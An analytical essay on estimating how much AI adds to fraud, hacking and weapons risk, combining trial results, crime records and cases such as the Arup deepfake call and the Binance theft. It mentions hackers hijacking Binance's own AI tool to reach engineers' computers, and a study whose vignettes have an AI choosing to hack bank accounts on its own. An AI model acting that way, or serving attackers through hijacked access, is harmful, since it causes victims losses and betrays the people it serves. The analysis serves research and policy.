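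Bottlenecks are one reason a large effect in a trial might produce only a small one in the records. Another is that volunteers usually start with less than criminals have. Someone who wants to send phishing emails can buy a kit with fake web pages and tested wording, and an experienced scammer has a script that has already worked on hundreds of people. A trial that compares AI with an untrained volunteer will overstate what AI adds for these criminals, but it may be about right for a beginner who doesn't know where to buy a kit.

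Victims and email providers also respond. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, which a gang sending millions can't do. When they tested AI as a defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 genuine ones. But a filter that wrongly blocked one real email in 20 would also raise no false alarms on 18 emails 40% of the time, and providers can't deploy a filter until they know its error rate much more precisely. Even so, a click rate from 2024 describes people who had seen few emails of this kind, and it would probably fall if everyone got five a week.

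Other differences make trials understate the effect. Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and 40% of those with AI never sent it a photograph of their work. A determined criminal has months, accomplices and a reason to learn the tool properly. Safeguards also vary between trials and between models, so a trial in which the model refused requests may be a poor guide to what a gang can do with an uncensored model on its own computer. Models also improve while researchers are writing up their results.

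Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so the real-world effect could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in a trial. We can sometimes tell which error is largest for a particular crime.

### Crime by crime

| Crime | Experiments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | AI gets 4.7 times as many clicks as spam, and as many as an expert | Complaints to IC3 fell by a third from 2023 to 2025 |
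| Romance scams | AI gets 46% of people to install an app, humans 18% | Reported losses rose 42% from 2023 to 2025, but were still below 2021 |
| Executive impersonation | Graded text answers, with no participants | Reported email compromise losses rose 3% in two years |
| Hacking | Little uplift from 2025 chatbots, but 2026 agents solve the same tasks alone | Beginners on forums reported little gain up to July 2026, while attackers seem to have exploited more flaws since |
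| Mass-casualty weapons | About 1.4 times the success in a laboratory, and 4.16 times the accuracy on a screen | Too few attacks to compare |

For phishing, the experimental and field evidence are easier to reconcile than they look. AI writes as well as an expert and far faster, which should produce more and better emails. But the emails must pass filters, and clicks must lead to payments. The experiment shows how AI could affect the first steps. Complaint data depend too much on reporting to show what happened at the payment step. An email provider's records of delivered and clicked messages would cover the steps between.

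Romance scams fit the bottleneck example quite well. The experiment found a large effect on trust, while losses rose, but not dramatically. We would expect this if senior staff were the bottleneck, but the recorded losses are also consistent with AI having had no effect.

Executive impersonation has the widest gap between what people fear and what researchers have tested. People fear cloned voices and fake video calls, but none of these experiments included either. A trial would be fairly simple. A company could let researchers call its accounts staff, using a cloned voice for half of the calls and a good human mimic for the rest, and count how many payments staff started in each group. The company would then cancel the payments.

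Until recently, trials and field evidence on hacking agreed. Volunteers in the RAND trial gained little from chatbots, and beginners on the forums complained that chatbots helped them little. The newer agents give reason to expect a change in the field records after spring 2026, and the apparent jump in exploited flaws since the summer is at least in the expected direction. Field records can also help researchers design the next trial. Guru and colleagues found a shift towards requests for help after a break-in, so researchers could start volunteers inside the network, with and without AI, instead of making everybody begin by breaking in.

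### Weapons that leave no records

For fraud, we have a million complaints a year and a handful of small experiments. For mass-casualty weapons, most of the evidence comes from experiments, and the lack of attacks is very weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. If the chance of a serious biological attack by a small group were 1% a year without AI and 3% with it, three years would pass without an attack 97% of the time without AI and 91% of the time with it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that AI had tripled the risk should still see a chance of about 48% after three years without an attack. Yet if such an attack killed 100,000 people, the extra two percentage points would amount to 2,000 expected deaths a year.

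We therefore have to rely almost entirely on trials, which can estimate how much likelier a novice is to succeed but not how many people would try. Hong and colleagues also left out buying the materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their range includes no effect, but it also includes a 2.6-fold increase, which would be very serious if it applied to making a weapon. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes an analysis arguing that the need for hands-on skill, the usual reason for reassurance, is a smaller obstacle than most people think.

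Larger trials can narrow the range. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared a model its developer had not yet released with ordinary internet access. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams. Testing before release also partly addresses the problem of results going out of date. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then novices could use better models than the ones tested.

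## Judging whether one crime depended on AI

Trials and loss totals can show at best AI's average effect, but a detective or claims handler usually has to explain one crime. The probability of necessity, meaning the chance that a particular loss would not have happened without AI, is always a judgement. An investigator can still make that judgement in a way that others can check.

Suppose the police arrest the gang behind the bail fraud and seize a laptop and three phones. They could work through the case like this:

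1. List the steps of the crime in order, from finding the victim to sharing out the money.
2. Mark each step where the gang used AI, and write down how anybody knows.
3. For each of those steps, find out what the gang would have done without AI, and estimate how likely that was to work.
4. Compare the result with similar crimes that people committed without AI.

The laptop contains a recording of the son's cloned voice saying the words the father remembers, and the voice-cloning company's records show that the recording was made from the gang's account an hour before the call. This is much better evidence than a victim's memory of how a voice sounded, which was nearly all the insurer had in the "Johannes" case of 2019. The gang had also asked a chatbot to tidy up the fake lawyer's script.

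In an old message, the gang's leader complains about paying a cousin who used to do the voices. Without AI, the gang would probably have gone back to the cousin. If the cousin had a 60% chance of convincing this father, and the untidied script had a 95% chance of being good enough, the fraud would have had about a 57% chance of succeeding without AI (0.6 × 0.95). There is therefore a 43% chance that the loss depended on AI.

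Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are unrelated, which isn't quite right, because a father who doubts the voice will also listen more critically to the lawyer. But the assumption hardly matters, because with those two chances, the chance of success without AI must lie between 55% and 60%. The guess about the cousin matters far more, and the police could improve it by finding out how many of the cousin's calls worked.

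### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, fraudsters stole about HK$200 million ($25.7 million) from a company in Hong Kong. The police account is in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to a legislator. An employee received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office, who invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Everyone else on the call was fake. He then authorised transfers to five local bank accounts. *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) identifies the company as Arup, a London-based professional services firm, and reports that he made more than a dozen transfers and discovered the fraud a week later.

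The police believe that the gang made the video from public clips of the impersonated officer and his voice. It was a recording, so the employee never spoke with anyone in it. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message. The Standard quotes a senior inspector as saying that this works because staff rarely interrupt their bosses, and the fake boss claims to be busy and leaves before anyone can ask a question.

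AI therefore mattered at one step, the video. The emails, secrecy, hurry and bank accounts were all standard in this kind of fraud long before 2024. But the video seems to have been important. According to Chen and Hu, the employee's earlier doubts faded when he saw the finance chief and several colleagues. If the gang had sent only emails and messages, he would probably not have paid.

Criminals can also impersonate people on video without AI. Between 2015 and 2016, a French gang impersonated Jean-Yves Le Drian, then the defence minister, in live video calls. According to DW, they wore silicone masks of Le Drian and sat behind an official-looking desk. They asked wealthy people to fund supposedly secret state operations. According to Nordot, prosecutors said a Turkish businessman sent more than $47 million, believing it would ransom two journalists held in Syria. That is nearly twice what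 Arup lost. Unlike the recording used against Arup, the man in the mask could also answer questions.

Mediapart reports that the fake minister contacted more than 150 people by phone and video, and fooled three. That 2% success rate covers everyone the French gang approached. The Arup employee had already joined the call and went on to pay, and someone like that is much more likely than the average target to have fallen for a good human impostor as well. So the 2% rate doesn't mean the Arup theft had a 98% chance of depending on AI. We also don't know how many companies the Arup gang tried before one paid.

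A mask would have been a poor substitute at Arup for other reasons. The gang would have needed several masks or lookalikes, because several familiar people had to be on the screen at once, and an employee may know a finance chief's face better than a rich stranger knows a minister's. Nobody on the call had to answer questions, though, so real footage dubbed by a mimic might have been enough if the picture was bad. The theft probably depended on AI if the gang would otherwise have used only emails and messages, but this is much less clear if it would have hired impostors, since the French case shows that impostors can steal $25 million without AI.

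Hong Kong police had recorded two other cases of deepfake fraud by the end of May 2024. In one, a trading company's employee lost nearly HK$4 million after a 30-minute video meeting with a fake finance chief. In the other, police arrested nine people suspected of using a face-swapping program to apply for online loans in other people's names. The gang used the program to get past the only check on their applications. Without it, they would have had to find people who resembled the stolen identity documents, or pay real people to apply. Police probably have the best evidence about AI in this case, because they caught the suspects, but it also involved the least money, with loans of only HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss.

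### The hijacked tool at Binance

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean hacking group, according to Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance published its initial findings on November 3. The table combines Greig's account of the laundering with those findings, as described in Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

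| Step | Where AI came in | What the hackers could have done without AI |
|---|---|---|
| In June, an employee downloads a tampered program after clicking a malicious advert | The employee wanted to install an AI coding tool | Used any other popular program as bait |
| In September, a fake recruiter gets another engineer to open a malicious "assignment" | No reported use | The same |
| On October 20, the hackers reach two more engineers' computers | They used one of Binance's own AI tools | Unknown |
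| The hackers take the money through an engineer's computer | No reported use | The same |
| They move the money through about 12,000 wallets | Probably ordinary automation, not an AI agent | The same |

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Of the other steps he said, "None of it required a model." That seems right, since fake recruiters and malicious adverts don't need AI, but the hackers might still have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages faster. The lack of any reported use is weak evidence that they didn't, because Binance's chief executive said the attackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went, and the company is describing its own security failure.

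Whether the theft depended on AI is then mostly a question about October 20, and the answer depends on which AI is assumed to be missing. If the hackers had lacked AI of their own, they could still have hijacked Binance's tool, so the theft would probably have gone ahead. If Binance had lacked the tool, the hackers would have needed another way to get from one engineer's computer to the others. They had spent months on the operation and were already inside, so they would surely have looked for one, but it is much harder to say whether they would have found it before somebody noticed them.

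Earlier thefts help only a little. The same group took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, but criminals already had generative AI by then, so that theft doesn't show what the group could do without it. Greig also reports Chainalysis figures in which the average loss from North Korean hacks of cryptocurrency firms rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The 2021 thefts show that these hackers could steal large sums before ChatGPT. The rise since then could be due to AI, higher cryptocurrency prices or the choice of richer targets. The $6.3 billion theft was large in good part because its target, Binance, is the world's largest exchange.

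### An offender who couldn't have done it alone

The Binance hackers were experts. Suppose instead that a 19-year-old who has never hacked anything uses an AI agent to break into 300 small companies with weak network passwords, and extorts $2,000 from each of 20 of them.

The data on his laptop would probably show whether he needed AI. If police find two years of failed attempts with ready-made hacking programs, followed by 300 successes in the month after he subscribed to the agent, he almost certainly couldn't have done it without the agent. His own history is a better baseline than any expert's opinion of how hard the attack was.

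But the 20 companies might have lost money even without the 19-year-old's AI, because weak passwords attract every criminal who scans the internet for them. If a company like these had a 30% chance of paying some other extortionist that year, the AI caused about $28,000 of the $40,000, assuming that the other criminals would have charged the same and that a company doesn't pay twice. So AI can be indispensable to the offender and still account for only part of the victims' losses. The opposite may be true at Arup, because a capable gang could have made money without AI, though perhaps not from Arup.

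### What police and court files add

Police files are the only records that regularly contain evidence from the offenders themselves. A seized phone can hold messages showing what the gang paid for its software, arguments about whether the software was any good, and the names of people it replaced. The phone may also hold a list of everyone the gang called, including those who hung up, and the gang's financial records from before it had AI. An investigator could use these to compare the gang's success rate with and without AI, which none of the records in the earlier sections allow.

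However, the police have little reason to record this comparison. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide by two lawyers at WilmerHale, explains that criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. A prosecutor must prove that the gang deceived the father and meant to. Whether a mimic would also have deceived him is irrelevant to the charge. Police arrested the Hong Kong loan suspects for conspiracy to defraud, which people can commit with or without software. The French gang stood trial for fraud and for using Le Drian's identity, and prosecutors could have brought the same charges if the gang had used a deepfake.

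Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023, but they keep no such figures for blackmail. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, from July 2026, officials reported 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026 but declined to say how many involved AI, explaining that AI is "merely one of the tools" for committing the offence. This is a sensible way to classify crimes, but it means that a researcher who wanted to count the cases involving AI would have to read all 2,143 files.

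When police do count such cases, their numbers can differ greatly from those in the news. The legislator who prompted the 2024 reply mentioned a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of that year. The police had one such case from that quarter, the Arup fraud. Chen and Hu cite Sumsub as the source for a tenfold rise in deepfake cases. Sumsub sells identity checks and may well have counted failed attempts that no victim noticed. The police had also found or received 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities, many advertising dubious investments, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

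We might learn more from prosecutions of the people who supply the tools. To convict a supplier of helping criminals, US prosecutors generally have to prove that it meant to help them; knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough. *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts Backpage, a classified advertising site whose managers edited prostitution adverts to get them past moderators, with FedEx, which shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies but gave them no special treatment. Backpage's executives went to prison or pleaded guilty, in a case full of evidence about what the site did for its customers, whereas prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial. A case against a voice-cloning service that coached fraudsters would probably produce customer lists, prices and complaints, which would be useful to researchers even if the lawyers never discussed what the customers would have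 done without the service.

### The legal "but for" test

To win damages, a claimant generally has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" what the defendant did. Like our question about AI, this legal test is counterfactual, but the court considers what would have happened without the defendant's conduct, not without the technology.

If the father sues the gang, the test is easy to apply and AI need not come up. Without the gang's call, he would have kept his $15,000, and the gang can't defend itself by saying that the cousin would have fooled him just as well.

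If he sues the company that cloned the voice, the court has to imagine the gang without that company's product, which is the post-AI baseline. If competitors sell equally good voice cloning, the company can argue that the gang would have used one of theirs, so its own product made no difference. Courts have long dealt with similar problems and sometimes ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. That test makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, but it doesn't measure how much harm AI added.

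The claimant must also show that the harm was close enough to the defendant's conduct, which lawyers call proximate causation. A criminal's decision to commit fraud comes between the cloning company's conduct and the harm to the father. A Daily Journal commentary on chatbots that help people kill suggests that developers and owners may be able to contest this link.

Civil cases against AI companies are nevertheless where courts are most likely to examine what AI changed. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* describes a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general against OpenAI and its chief executive, alongside a criminal investigation of the company. The plaintiff in such a case has reason to argue that the harm depended on the chatbot, and the company that it would have happened anyway. If the case reaches trial, both sides will hire experts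 to support their arguments.

### How people assign the cause

Jurors, journalists and detectives all have to choose which of many causes to mention, and they may choose by something other than the counterfactual. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five experiments with nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system each played a part in the hacking of bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. One experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself:

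| Story | User as cause | AI as cause | Likelihood of losses without the user | Likelihood of losses without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 24 | 22 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 41 | 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 48 | 29 |

The story in which the user orders the hacking is the closest to ordinary crime. Participants rated the user as clearly more of a cause than the AI, yet they thought the losses were about as unlikely to have happened without the user as without the AI. Their ratings of cause therefore reflected more than what would have happened otherwise. Carro and Lagnado think the difference comes from autonomy, since people see an AI that follows orders as having little control over the outcome.

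Participants blamed the person more than the AI whether the person gave the order or followed it. When the AI gave the order and a person carried out the hacking, they rated the person at 83 and the AI at 57.

In another version, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Introducing a developer who had skipped safety tests, or ignored their results, also lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI.

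The participants were members of the public reading invented stories in which every fact was certain, and a detective with a case file may do better. They also had no information about what else the user could have done, such as hiring a hacker, so their low estimates of the losses without AI don't account for substitutes. But people who write about real crimes often lack this information too, and they probably share some of the same instincts. A police officer who thinks of AI as a criminal's tool would then tend to leave it out of the file, as the Hong Kong police do with blackmail. A reporter who describes an "AI agent" with several components acting on its own may make the criminals seem incidental.

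Coverage of the Binance theft shows how much accounts can differ when few facts are known. On October 30, before Binance published any findings, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported a warning that the theft was a sign of many AI attacks to come. Three days later, the headline of Constantin (2026), *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, presented the hackers' use of AI as fact, but the summary below it described this as what security experts believe. After Binance's report, the headline of Landymore's article blamed employees for "vibe coding", a reference to the download in June, after which Binance replaced the employee's computer and changed the credentials. Landymore also wondered whether the fake recruiter's photos came from AI, and acknowledged that the report left this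 unclear.

Within a week, the explanation had shifted from the attackers' use of AI to the victim's careless use of it. The June download did expose who worked on the wallet team, but hackers can learn such things in other ways. Earlier research that Carro and Lagnado cite found that people pick out the action that broke a rule as the cause, which may be why an employee's careless download made a better headline than a badly set permission. Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told the Oxford Union that AI was helping attackers. He may be right, but as the founder of an exchange that was robbed, he has an obvious reason to emphasize how capable attackers have become.

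### What an investigator should write down

One well-investigated crime reveals little about crime in general, but a few hundred could reveal more if investigators recorded the same details about each. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) presents a coding scheme for frauds that use AI-generated voices, faces or messages, and applies it to the Arup case. The scheme covers the channels the fraudsters used, the pressure they applied, how long the victim had to decide, whether the victim tried to check, and the loss. Most investigators could fill in these useful details from an ordinary case file.

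However, the scheme can't show whether a crime depended on AI, because it has no field for what the offender would have done without it. It also can't include ordinary frauds for comparison, because the only choices for AI use are "confirmed", "likely" and "alleged". Ashraf marks AI use in the Arup case as "confirmed" based on the police assessment, although the police said only that they believed AI was used and were still investigating. He also enters "no" for whether the employee tried to verify the request, but notes only that this is "not documented".

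A scheme for pooling cases would need at least these fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Route into the sample | Random draw, referral, victim's suspicion of AI, or press report |
| Steps | Each step of the crime, with its date |
| AI at each step | Tool and purpose, and whether it belonged to the offender or the victim. "None" and "unknown" are separate answers |
| Evidence of AI use | Seized device, provider's records, recording, offender's messages, or only the victim's belief |
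| Search | What the investigators examined, so that "none found" doesn't mean "nobody looked" |
| Fallback | What the offender had used before, had ready or could have bought, and its price |
| Attempts | How many people the offender approached, with and without AI |
| Loss | Money taken, money recovered, and the period |
| Chance of the same loss without AI | A range from each of two people working separately, against a stated baseline |

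An analyst can estimate the total loss that depended on AI by multiplying each loss by the chance that it depended on AI, then adding the results. Suppose three frauds took $15,000, $200,000 and $2,000, and the chances are 43%, 10% and 90%. The estimated loss that depended on AI is $28,250 out of $217,000, or 13%. Averaging the three percentages would give 48%, because the small fraud would count as much as the big one. This estimate of 13% leaves out the other people the gangs would have called instead, so the record has to include the number of attempts.

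The last field is the most likely to go wrong, and investigators could test it before relying on it. They could take closed cases from before 2022, remove the outcomes, and ask the same people to estimate how likely each fraud was to succeed. If they give a group of frauds a 20% chance and half of them succeeded, they underrate what criminals can do without AI and will overstate how much AI matters. Investigators could also give some of them a file that says "AI" and others the same file with "software" instead. If the estimates differ, the word is affecting their judgement, and the police should use the "software" version for everyone.
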